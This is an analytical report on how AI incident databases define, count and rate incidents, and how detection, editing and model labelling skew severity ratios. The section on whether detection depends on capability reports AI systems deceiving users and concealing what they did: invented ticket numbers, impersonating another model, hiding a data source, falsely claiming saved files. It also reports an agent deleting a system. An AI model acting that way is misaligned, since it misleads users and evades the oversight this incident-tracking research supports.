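A company can discover a problem on a huge scale and add almost nothing to an incident database. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that around 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues use an estimate of about 850 million weekly users by December, which would make that nearly 1.3 million people. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events. If the measured rate shifted from 0.15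 to 0.20 per cent, the count would rise by more than 400,000 people a week without any change in what users wrote.

Most of these conversations are not AI failures. Using OpenAI's published test results, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT gave an undesirable answer in about 60 per cent of difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025, and in about 8 per cent from October. By this estimate, ChatGPT improved in the same year that the AIID's count of such incidents rose sixfold. OpenAI's announcement added only one incident to that count.

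Companies are also monitoring the AI agents they use internally. They can log each command an agent runs, have another AI system look for suspicious actions, and require a person to approve risky ones. This makes a company more likely to detect an incident, such as an agent deleting a test database, but q_m doesn't change if nobody outside hears about it. If the company later publishes its logs, incidents detected over several years could enter the public count all at once.

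Monitoring can also change R, the true ratio of minor to severe incidents. Suppose there would have been 10,000 minor and 50 severe incidents, but a new monitor alerts staff in time to prevent 20 of the severe ones. If those 20 become near harms and count as minor, there are 10,020 minor incidents and 30 severe ones, and R rises from 200 to 334. This is a real improvement, but in the records it would look much like an increase in q_m.

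### Deciding that AI was involved

Someone who notices a failure still has to realise that AI caused it, and that judgement can change while the failures stay the same. An accountant who found a corrupted spreadsheet in 2022 would probably have blamed a colleague, but in 2026 may check what the AI agent did overnight. In the taxi example, suppose the share of noticed obstructions that people correctly attribute to the driving system rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the share of noticed serious injuries rises from 90 to 100 per cent. The database would then have 180 obstructions and about 33 injuries, and r would rise from 3.3 to 5.4.

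Even people with full access to the facts can disagree about the cause. *Scheming in the wild* lists a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business after Kiro, the company's own coding agent, deleted part of a system to rebuild it. Amazon blamed a person who had misconfigured the access permissions. These accounts can both be true, since the agent could delete the system only because somebody had given it permission. Whether this counts as an AI incident depends on how much an editor blames the software.

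Cyberattacks that use AI are even harder to count, because the attacker's tools are usually hidden. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Observers suspect that AI played a part in many of the attacks, but the number is unknown. Japan had 83 AI incidents in those 16 days if attackers used AI in a tenth of the cases, and 664 if they used it in four fifths. The higher figure is over four times the AIID's largest recent quarterly batch.

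The rise in breach reports is therefore poor evidence of how many breaches involved AI. Investigators could raise the estimate from 83 to 664 by learning to recognise the traces of AI agents, even if there were no new attacks. They could also overcount if companies began blaming AI for breaches caused by weak passwords.

Better attribution might lower r in this case. A company is more likely to pay for a forensic investigation after losing a million customers' records than after losing ten, so investigators would identify AI in the severe attacks first. The minor ones would still be classed as ordinary breaches and stay out of the database.

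### Does detection depend on capability?

As AI systems become more capable, their failures may become harder to notice. *Scheming in the wild* describes several cases of concealment. Over several months, the chatbot Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. A model made by the Chinese company Moonshot spent seven hours passing itself off as Claude Opus. Google's Gemini used stored personal information about a user, then claimed it had made a logical guess.

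In the first two cases the chatbot eventually admitted that its statements were false, and in the third the user could read the model's reasoning, which included the plan to hide the source. A system that never admitted anything and whose reasoning users couldn't see would have left much less evidence. The researchers found no clear real-world case of a model's written reasoning misrepresenting how it had reached its answer, but they suspect that users would struggle to notice one, so such cases may be common or very rare.

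These examples show that AI systems sometimes conceal what they have done, but not that concealment grows with capability, because the study doesn't compare stronger and weaker models under the same conditions. The laboratory evidence is suggestive, since some models behave differently when the prompt hints at a test. But a more capable model may also make fewer of the mistakes it would have a reason to hide.

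If failures do become harder to notice, q_m will probably fall first. Missing money or a dead patient will usually prompt an investigation whatever the AI system has reported, unless the harm resembles ordinary misfortune. Invented test results in a small software project, however, may never attract attention. Then r would also fall, and failures would look more severe than before.

*Scheming in the wild* provides more direct evidence that the choice of monitor matters. It gave 52 posts to nine language models and compared their scores with those of two human experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus. Three other models also showed what statisticians call substantial agreement, four showed moderate agreement and one showed only fair agreement. A project that used the model that agreed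 least with the experts would have counted different incidents from the same posts.

The two experts' ratings agreed with each other at 0.70, but this doesn't mean that the model judged better than a person, because the consensus was mostly an average of two opinions, which is easier to match than one person's. Claude Opus 4.6 was also judging its own record in some cases, including one where it had told a user that it had saved files to disk when it hadn't.

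A more capable monitor may find more incidents, but it may also reject false ones, as the OECD's newer models may have done with AIM's older entries. r then rises or falls depending on whether the false entries were mostly minor or severe.

If failures become harder to notice while database searches improve, the two effects could also cancel out in the minor count. In the taxi example, if people noticed only 25 per cent of obstructions instead of 50, but the database started to capture every published report, it would still contain 100 obstructions. The number of recorded serious injuries would rise from 30 to about 38, and r would fall from 3.3 to 2.7.

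## How do changing definitions and counting rules move the counts?

Incident counts can change even when people notice, disclose and submit the same events, because editors decide which events qualify and how many incidents each story contains. In the taxi example, 80 per cent of the obstructions that reach the database fit its definition of an incident. If a tighter definition covered only half of them, recorded obstructions would fall from 100 to about 63. Every serious injury would still qualify, so r would fall from 3.3 to 2.1.

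### How the AIID's rules developed

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began without a precise definition of an AI incident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* describes it as a collection of cases in which intelligent systems caused safety, fairness or other real-world problems. Because experts disagree about what counts as AI, the database's maintainers chose to accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. They asked contributors to submit any event they were unsure about, and expected shared criteria to emerge from the cases.

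The database has covered near harms as well as harms since its public launch in November 2020. For example, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes Incident 8, which is about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, as a near harm.

By 2022 the review queue had filled with reports of risks that had not yet harmed anybody. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category for them, the "issue", meaning an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. In a blog post, McGregor and colleagues give the example of research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. They class it as an issue rather than an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness.

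The AIID had at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but the editors were waiting for a known misidentification of a Palestinian before they created an incident. They considered treating the surveillance itself as a harm to privacy, but human guards might do similar harm without the software, in which case AI would not be the cause. Without a known misidentification, the reports did not add to the incident count.

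The new category probably had little effect on the number of incidents, because editors had not been accepting these reports as incidents. It matters more to researchers who count issues with the minor incidents, because doing so raises r without any new harm.

Version 2 of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, is much longer than its predecessor, but most of its counting rules seem to describe what editors already did:

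| Rule | New in October 2026? |
|---|---|
| A risk without an event is an issue | No, it dates from 2022 |
| A close repeat of a known incident is a variant | No, it dates from 2022 |
| A near harm is an incident | No, the first public guide already covered near harms |
| Outages, and errors that nobody relied on, usually don't count | Probably not, as the guide's list of changes leaves it out |
| A campaign and one of its parts can both be incidents | Listed as "new or clarified", but the AIID had both kinds of record by 2024 |
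| Editors can name privacy or "epistemic integrity" (people's ability to find out what is true) as the harmed interest | Yes, as vocabulary |

The new vocabulary doesn't change the test for inclusion, but it could affect which cases editors accept. An incident needs a harmed party, and an editor who can enter "Privacy" as that party may be more willing to accept a case like the checkpoints.

Atherton and McGregor apply the guide to new records and to old ones that editors are already revising, and leave wider revisions to planned clean-ups. There is therefore no reason to expect a sharp break in the counts in October 2026, but a series that spans that date may mix old and new standards for years.

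### Folding repeats into variants

A chatbot or translation tool can make the same mistake thousands of times, and each incident record takes an editor's time. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the variant, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Editors can collect variants under the original incident, so a count of incident IDs does not include them.

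The rule removes mostly minor events, because minor failures repeat more often. Suppose that 40 of the 100 minor records in the taxi example are close repeats, but only three of the 30 severe ones are. Merging the repeats with the original incidents leaves 60 minor and 27 severe incidents, and r falls from 3.3 to 2.2.

The exceptions in the 2026 guide probably widen this difference. Editors may record a repeat as a separate incident if merging it into an existing one would hide a distinct location, an institutional response or something of historical significance. A second fatal crash will usually bring an investigation and a second stalled taxi usually won't, so the crash is more likely to qualify for a separate record.

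The rule also has more effect as a product ages. In the first year, most failures are of a new kind, but by the fifth year most may be repeats. If editors apply the rule consistently, the number of minor incidents recorded will fall even if the product fails as often as ever and the press covers every failure.

Editors can't apply the variant rule consistently. Paeth and colleagues note that the AIID has several separate entries for crashes involving the same car models, and that reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one cause from another. The 2026 guide advises against calling an event a variant when the system is unknown or the mechanism differs. Better technical disclosure could therefore lower the count by showing editors that two crashes had the same cause.

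A single record can also cover several severe events. Incident 711 is about an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A researcher who counts it as one severe incident, and has no separate records for the crashes, will miss at least a dozen of them.

### Where the lower limit lies

The AIID doesn't require serious harm. A court filing that somebody had to correct or an unjustified account suspension can be enough. But Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary inconvenience, however many people it affects. A chatbot outage that draws thousands of complaints isn't an incident unless it has a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

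A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count as an incident if nobody relies on it. For example, if a lawyer's AI tool invents a precedent, it isn't an incident if the lawyer catches the error in a private draft, but it is if the lawyer files the precedent with a court.

This limit affects only minor events, so moving it changes r directly. Lowering it slightly could add many incidents, because small errors are so common. The limit also depends on what people allege. McGregor and colleagues explained in 2022 that most decisions are based on whether somebody claims the event meets the definition. If users start to describe wrong answers as financial or psychological harm, more of those errors will count as incidents.

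The records on chatbots and self-harm show how much the rule can matter. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching AIID incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but half of the 12 were safety tests or composite accounts. The 2026 guide advises against accepting failures that stay inside testing or general claims that don't describe a particular episode, though editors can make exceptions. If editors had followed this advice strictly, they would have accepted only the six individual cases for 2025, and the number of incidents would have tripled instead of rising sixfold.

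### Near harms and built-in safeguards

An event counts as a near harm only if something independent of the AI system prevents the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that shuts itself down usually doesn't, because its built-in safeguard worked as designed.

Better safeguards can therefore remove events from the database even if the underlying fault is as common as before. In this fictional example, a company's robots make 1,000 dangerous movements a year:

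| Robots | Stopped by the robot itself | Stopped by a worker (near harms) | Injuries | Near harms per injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard | 500 | 490 | 10 | 49 |
| Better at stopping all movements | 900 | 98 | 2 | 49 |
| Better at stopping slow movements only | 900 | 90 | 10 | 9 |

In the second row, workers face a fifth as many near harms and injuries. But the robots malfunction as often as before, so the danger would return if the safeguard failed. In the third row, the new safeguard stops only slow movements that workers would have stopped anyway. Injuries stay at ten, while near harms per injury fall from 49 to nine. A researcher might conclude that the robots' failures had become more severe, though the same ten people would have been hurt with the old safeguard.

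Perfect recording wouldn't solve this problem, because a movement that the robot stops isn't an incident under the AIID's definition. The true ratio R therefore changes along with r. Only the manufacturer's logs could show that the fault was still as common as before.

The same thing may be happening with AI agents. An agent's attempt to delete a customer database can count as a near harm if an employee cancels the command at the last moment, but probably not if the agent's own permission settings block it. As companies replace human approval with automatic blocks, fewer of these attempts will be counted as near harms.

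The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and company procedures, so it isn't always clear what is outside the system. A test driver whose job is to brake when a self-driving car makes a mistake could count as an outside factor or as part of the safeguard. The guide's examples don't settle the question, and the answer affects how to classify every mistake that a test driver corrects.

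### How the OECD draws the line

The OECD puts near misses in a different category. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
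- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, and they state that this includes near misses. The Uber cars that ran red lights are therefore an incident in the AIID, but if nobody came to harm they are a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The two organisations would probably also differ on other events:

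| Event | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars run red lights but harm nobody | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| A robot stops its own dangerous movement | Usually not an incident | Probably a hazard |
| Researchers show that altered street signs fool image recognition | Issue | Probably a hazard |
| A company infringes copyright by training a model on protected books | Usually not an incident | Incident |

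The last row differs because the OECD covers harm from developing a system, while the AIID's editors don't accept an event merely because someone collected data to train AI.

No filter makes AIM's counts match the AIID's. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Leaving out the hazards removes near misses that the AIID counts as minor incidents, but including them adds forecasts of job losses and other worries that the AIID would reject.

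Paeth and colleagues planned to align the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards. The October 2026 guide still counts near harms as incidents. If the AIID also moved near harms into the issues category, and 25 of the 100 minor records were near harms, r would drop from 3.3 to 2.5.

The OECD's definition has changed as well. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, quote a 2023 version that covered harm to people, property and the environment, and infringements of human rights. The 2024 version also mentions critical infrastructure and intellectual property. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that each jurisdiction can still decide which incidents and hazards to cover, so two countries could use the same definitions and get different counts.

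*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports no consensus on the meaning of "AI incident" as of July 2025. It counts near misses as incidents, as the AIID does. AIAAIC's definition, which Agarwal and Nene also quote, requires that the event "becomes public". Taken literally, this excludes any failure a company keeps secret, so nobody could use the definition to ask what share of incidents goes unreported.

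### One incident or many?

Some events are hard to count under any definition. Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID's records, which then covered more than 750 incidents, to find out which kinds of incidents had caused editors the most trouble.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The AIID has a single record for the whole affair, although each family could count as a separate incident. If editors had split it into 1,000 severe incidents, the 30 severe records in the taxi example would become 1,029, and r would fall from 3.3 to 0.1.

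Other records have no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended videos alleging election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues think it is unclear whether this directly harmed any individual viewer, but they see a danger to society. The AIID accepts such cases, so researchers must decide whether a single record that concerns a whole electorate is minor or severe.

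Sometimes the facts are impossible to obtain. A company may not have kept logs showing what its system did, and deciding whether AI caused a harm means judging what would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some uncertainty would remain even if the law required companies to report incidents. This uncertainty can reduce the count later, because editors may reclassify or remove an incident if new evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved.

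An influence operation can be counted as one incident or as several. By 2024 the AIID had records of broad Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate record of a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The 2026 guide explicitly allows a campaign and one of its parts to be separate incidents, even if both rest on the same news report. The part must be useful as a record in its own right, for example because it has its own victim or consequence. Editors aren't supposed to create an incident for every post.

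This rule can only add records, and its effect on r depends on whether those records are severe or minor. Suppose the database has ten severe campaigns and editors add a separate record for one part of each. If the parts are also severe, the number of severe records rises from 30 to 40 and r falls from 3.3 to 2.5. If they are minor, the number of minor records rises from 100 to 110 and r rises to 3.7. r seems more likely to fall, because the parts with a clear victim and an official response tend to be the most harmful.

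### A few people find and edit most incidents

The AIID depends on fewer people than readers might infer from its submission figures. Mengesha and colleagues counted 934 submissions from an unknown number of anonymous contributors, in addition to those from 123 named contributors. A minority of contributors actively search for incidents, using keyword alerts, language models and translation software.

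Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database on 5 May 2024. Three of them, Daniel Atherton (149 incidents), Khoa Lam (93) and Kate Perkins (21), were also editors in 2023. These three had submitted 40 per cent of the incidents, so much of the database came from people who also helped to decide what belonged in it.

In *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), four editors, two of them volunteers, describe their work. They note that half of the active editors got the role by submitting many good incidents. Lam's biggest challenge was deciding whether something was an incident at all, and Perkins found it time-consuming to establish when the harm first occurred.

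According to the AI Incident Database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, much of the original data came from people at organisations in the Partnership on AI, which helps to explain why Google, Facebook and Amazon were among the companies with the most incidents.

The database has grown unevenly:

| Date | Incidents in the AIID | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Just under 100 | |
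| December 2022 | Just over 400 | About 13 |
| May 2023 | 500 | About 19 |
| May 2024 | 657 | About 13 |
| March 2025 | 962 | About 30 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,460 | About 36 |

The number of incidents more than doubled during 2022. McGregor and colleagues saw this as the start of a faster pace of reporting and expected the curve to become vertical as companies released generative AI. But Lam and another editor, Janet Schwartz, had joined the staff in May and June, and Atherton had started volunteering in June. The extra editors explain the doubling at least as well as extra failures would. Many of the additions may also have been older events, which would fit the dip in reports for 2022 that the George Washington University students found.

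Between May 2023 and May 2024 the database grew more slowly, although generative AI use was spreading quickly. AI systems probably weren't failing less often. Editors may have had less time or merged more repeats into existing incidents.

Growth since then has come mostly from more incidents per contributor. From 2024 to spring 2026, the number of named submitters rose 28 per cent, from 96 to 123, while the number of incidents almost doubled.

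A shortage of editors' time changes r unless it affects minor and severe incidents equally, and it probably affects minor ones more. A fatal crash is easy to recognise as an incident, but a borderline case near the lower limit takes more thought and is easier to put off. A backlog would therefore lower r, and r would rise again when new editors cleared it.

### Why recent years fill in later

AIID assigns each incident to the year the harm happened, not the year an editor added it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, for a continuing harm, the date it first occurred. If neither is known, editors can use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the article they are using.

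A harm that began in 2023 and came to light in 2026 is therefore added to the total for 2023. The total for the most recent year is always missing harms that have not yet come to light. The fallback dates can instead raise a later year's total by placing an old event of unknown date in the year of the lawsuit.

Nobody seems to have published the AIID's reporting delays by severity, but severe incidents probably account for most of those reported very late. A sudden death will be in the news within a day or two, but a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot may become public only when the family sues, and a wrongful arrest only when a court dismisses the case. Minor failures, such as a self-driving taxi blocking a street, are usually reported immediately or not at all, since few people sue over them.

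If this is right, the latest year will look too mild at first. The fictional table shows the incidents of a single year, 2025, as a database might record them at three dates:

| Counted at the end of | Minor | Severe | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 80 | 15 | 5.3 |
| 2026 | 95 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 2027 | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |

A researcher who compared the first row with a complete earlier year, in which r was also 3.3, would conclude that failures had become less severe. If an editor searches a country's old newspapers and finds mainly minor incidents, r for the earlier years will rise, which has the opposite effect.

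Revisions to a year's published total can be large. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported 123 AIID incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024 and a rise of 56.4 per cent, which implies that the 2023 total had grown by about a fifth between editions, to about 149. Comparing 233 with the original 123 would give a rise of 89 per cent.

The 2026 edition also gives 233 for 2024, although the AIID has continued to add older incidents. Stanford HAI may have reused its earlier number. If the total for 2024 had grown by a fifth as well, it would be about 280, and the 362 incidents of 2025 would be a rise of less than 30 per cent instead of 55. But that comparison would also be unfair, because the AIID has had less time to add incidents from 2025.

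Researchers can measure these revisions because the AIID publishes weekly snapshots of the whole database. Counting the incidents from 2024 in snapshots from several dates would show how quickly that year's count grew. Sorting the late additions by severity would show whether r for that year had risen or fallen.

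## What do the severity labels show, and how reliable are they?

The AIID's editors decide what counts as an incident, but anyone who wants to calculate r also has to decide which incidents were severe. In an early attempt to label severity, two annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, independently classified each incident in a batch of about 100. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear.

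The value of r depends on which incidents count as severe. If only the six labelled severe count, r is about 13 (77 to 6). If the moderate ones, which can involve injuries, count too, r is 3.6 (65 to 18). If all 16 unclear incidents turned out to be severe, r under the stricter cut-off would drop from about 13 to 3.5.

At least one severity label seems to be wrong. The annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents. Under CSET's definitions, an incident is "severe" if someone dies and "critical" if many people die. But only six incidents are labeled severe and at most one can be labeled critical, so at least one fatal incident has a lower label or none.

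CSET also counted harm that nearly happened. An incident was severe if it "almost" killed somebody, so a self-driving car that ran a red light and just missed a pedestrian could count as severe. On a scale that counts only actual harm, the same event would be negligible.

### How the MIT tracker rates severity

CSET later published a more detailed framework, *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which left severity to future versions. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, the tool behind Booth's figures on malicious use, took its types of harm from CSET's taxonomy and added a severity scale: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

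The tracker uses a language model to read the AIID's reports on an incident, summarise them and list the harms (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each type of harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for each rating so that people can look into mistakes.

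The scale began with ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, malicious content and loss of privacy. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, it now has 13, after the addition of psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse. If researchers classify each incident by its highest rating in any category, adding categories can change r, because a new category can raise an incident's highest rating but never lower it. Suppose a database has 300 minor and 10 severe incidents, and 20 of the minor ones also caused severe psychological harm. Once that harm is rated, there are 280 minor and 30 severe incidents, and r falls from 30 to 9.3.

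Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a scale based on CSET's framework and Mylius's work when they asked 272 experts to forecast harm from AI. Its upper levels have these thresholds:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
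| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

Under these thresholds, a driverless taxi killing one pedestrian counts as substantial harm, not severe harm. One of the tracker's preset filters selects incidents at level 4 or above. A researcher who used that cut-off with these thresholds would count most fatal AI incidents, and nearly all fraud against individuals, as minor. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) describes a British widow who lost about £500,000 to scammers posing as the actor Jason Momoa, a loss below the threshold for substantial financial harm.

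By June 2026, the tracker had given ten incidents its highest rating for direct financial harm. It is implausible that each cost over $100 billion, so either the tracker uses a threshold lower than that or the model rated some losses too highly.

Mylius acknowledges that the levels aren't equivalent across types of harm. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a permanent authoritarian regime, which might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million that count as catastrophic. Using an incident's highest rating in any category therefore treats a level 4 for privacy as equal to a level 4 for physical harm, which few people would accept.

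### What the tracker shows

Nobody seems to have published a yearly ratio of minor to severe incidents from the tracker. Its interactive chart can group each year's incidents by their highest rating, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the trends in words and gives no yearly counts by severity. Readers therefore can't calculate r for each year from the published findings.

The initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents rated moderate or high in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, which is the closest thing to a trend. Stanford HAI put the rise in all AIID incidents at 56 per cent. If "almost doubled" means a factor of 1.9, these incidents' share of the database grew by about a fifth. That suggests r fell, but not necessarily that any one type of harm got worse. A deepfake scam can involve financial loss, malicious content and a breach of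 privacy at once, so a rise in such scams would also raise that share.

The initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that severity ratings for toxic and malicious content have risen over the past seven years, with fewer negligible ratings each year. Only one incident in the database had a direct environmental harm rating above negligible.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and 10 at level 5. The ratio between these counts, about 117, means little because level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so most of the 1,166 may not have cost anyone money. A ratio for physical harm has the same problem, because every faked video that hurt nobody counts as a negligible physical incident.

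For each type of harm, the data also contain separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the description. Giudici and colleagues found that in all ten categories the inferred ratings leaned at least as far towards the severe end as the direct ones. Two researchers could therefore get different values of r from the same file, and the lower value would probably come from the inferred ratings.

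Giudici and colleagues suggest using a second measure, a version of the Gini index of inequality, to help decide which harms need attention. The index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five severity levels. It is highest for environmental harm because nearly every incident is at the bottom level, so it would be a poor guide to priorities here. Giudici and colleagues also warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity.

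### More fraud and more deepfakes

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents in the AIID every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, while the share due to AI systems that weren't capable or robust enough fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

The news site Cybernews analysed 346 AIID incidents from 2025. According to Voice&Data, 179 involved deepfakes and 132 involved fraud, including 107 that involved both. Another 37 concerned violent or unsafe content, and these had some of the worst outcomes, including suicides.

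The effect on r depends on which ratings a researcher uses. Suppose a database has 90 minor and 10 severe incidents, and editors add 100 deepfake scams. None of the scams physically injures anybody, but 30 get a severe rating for malicious content.

| Rating used | r before | Minor after | Severe after | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm only | 9 | 190 | 10 | 19 |
| Highest rating in any category | 9 | 160 | 40 | 4 |

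AI failures appear to have become half as likely to be severe if researchers count only physical harm, but twice as likely if they use the highest rating. Neither result shows whether crashes or scams have become worse. The real data may behave more like the second row when researchers use the highest rating, because malicious content had the most severe direct ratings of the ten categories in Giudici and colleagues' analysis.

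### How well do people and models agree?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot test of the ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the AIID's reports on ten incidents. They followed the same instructions as the tracker's model and rated ten types of harm for each incident, which gave 100 severity ratings per reviewer. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on consensus ratings, which the initiative compared with the ratings from eight language models.

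The two reviewers' own severity ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.31. This measure compares their disagreement with the amount that chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. "Quadratic" means that each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. A score of 0.31 means that the reviewers' weighted disagreement was 69 per cent of what chance would produce. By the usual convention this is "fair" agreement, the second-lowest of five grades above zero.

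Kappa can be low even when people usually agree. Suppose two reviewers each rate 100 incidents and call 90 minor and 10 severe. They agree on 84 of the minor ones and four of the severe ones. Their ratings match 88 times out of 100, but kappa is only 0.33 because most of those matches would be expected by chance when so many incidents are rated minor. Both reviewers would calculate an r of 9, even though they agree on only four severe incidents. A low kappa therefore suggests that individual labels may be unreliable, but doesn't by itself show that r is wrong. To determine that, we need to know how often minor incidents are labeled severe and severe incidents are labeled minor.

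Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded the human score on severity by the widest margins. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were the strongest models across all five classification tasks in the pilot, which also covered causes and types of risk. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent. When the researchers ran it three times on the same incidents, its answers matched 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for Haiku 4.5. A model's severity ratings can therefore match people's fairly well even if its answers often vary between runs.

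The initiative concludes that the best models are about as accurate as its human reviewers. But the reviewers were not very accurate on severity, and the models were compared with a consensus, which is easier to match than another individual's rating. The pilot also covered only ten types of harm, so it provides no evidence about the three that are new to the scale.

Earlier spot-checks suggest a similar level of reliability. Mylius estimated that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, most often for qualitative harms such as damage to democratic norms. Some of these errors don't affect r, such as rating an incident 1 instead of 2 when the cut-off is between levels 3 and 4.

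### How small labelling errors change r

Because minor incidents far outnumber severe ones, mislabelling even a small share of the minor ones can greatly inflate the severe count. Suppose a database has 300 minor and 10 severe incidents, so that r, the ratio of minor to severe, is 30 with perfect labels. If a model labels 2 per cent of the minor incidents severe and 20 per cent of the severe ones minor, it adds six incidents to the severe group and removes two. That leaves 296 minor and 14 severe, and r falls to about 21. If the model instead labels 5 per cent of the minor incidents severe, with the same error rate for severe ones, it counts 287 minor and 23 severe incidents, 15 of which are really minor, and r falls to about 12.

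In general, if a is the share of minor incidents that the model labels severe and b is the share of severe ones that it labels minor, a database with m minor and s severe incidents gives

r = (m(1 − a) + sb) / (ma + s(1 − b))

Steady labelling errors don't cancel out of a trend the way a steady bias in recording does. A recording bias multiplies the two counts, but labelling errors move incidents from one count to the other. The table shows what happens if the number of severe incidents doubles from 10 to 20 while the number of minor ones stays at 300:

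| Minor labelled severe | Severe labelled minor | r with 10 severe | r with 20 severe | Fall in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30.0 | 15.0 | 50% |
| 2% | 20% | 21.1 | 13.5 | 36% |
| 5% | 20% | 12.5 | 9.3 | 25% |

The true value of r has halved. A model with the higher error rate would show it falling by only a quarter, because minor incidents mislabelled as severe make up much of the severe count in both years and hide part of the increase.

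A researcher who knew a and b could calculate the correct counts, but ten incidents are far too few to estimate a and b. If all ten were minor, the expected number of errors would be 0.2 at a 2 per cent error rate and 0.5 at 5 per cent, so the most likely result in either case would be no errors. People would have to check roughly 1,000 minor incidents to measure a 2 per cent error rate to within about one percentage point.

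The tracker also records the model's confidence in its classification of each incident. Keeping only the confident classifications could remove more minor incidents than severe ones and lower r, because minor incidents probably have shorter and vaguer reports.

### Replacing the model

In June 2026 the initiative announced that it would reclassify all the AIID's reports with an updated choice of model and revised prompts. At that point the tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4. It had already changed models at least once, because Mylius described it in April 2025 as using the latest version of Claude Sonnet, and Sonnet 4 came out a month later.

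A new model can change r even if it is more accurate. Some models give high ratings more readily than others, and some tend to use only a narrow part of the scale. New wording in the instructions can matter as much. When eight models applied the risk levels in the EU's AI Act during the pilot, four agreed with the human consensus less than chance would predict. Clearer instructions brought Opus 4.6 up to the human level. The researchers had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on others. The initiative plans to set some incidents aside for later checks.

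Suppose there are 300 minor and 10 severe incidents every year. One model rates the incidents of 2023 and 2024 and labels 2 per cent of the minor ones severe. Its replacement rates those of 2025 and 2026 and labels 5 per cent of the minor ones severe. Both label 20 per cent of severe incidents minor. r then falls from 21 to 12 in 2025, and failures seem to have become much more severe. If the new model rates all four years, r is 12 throughout, which is further than 21 from the correct value of 30 but correctly shows no change over time.

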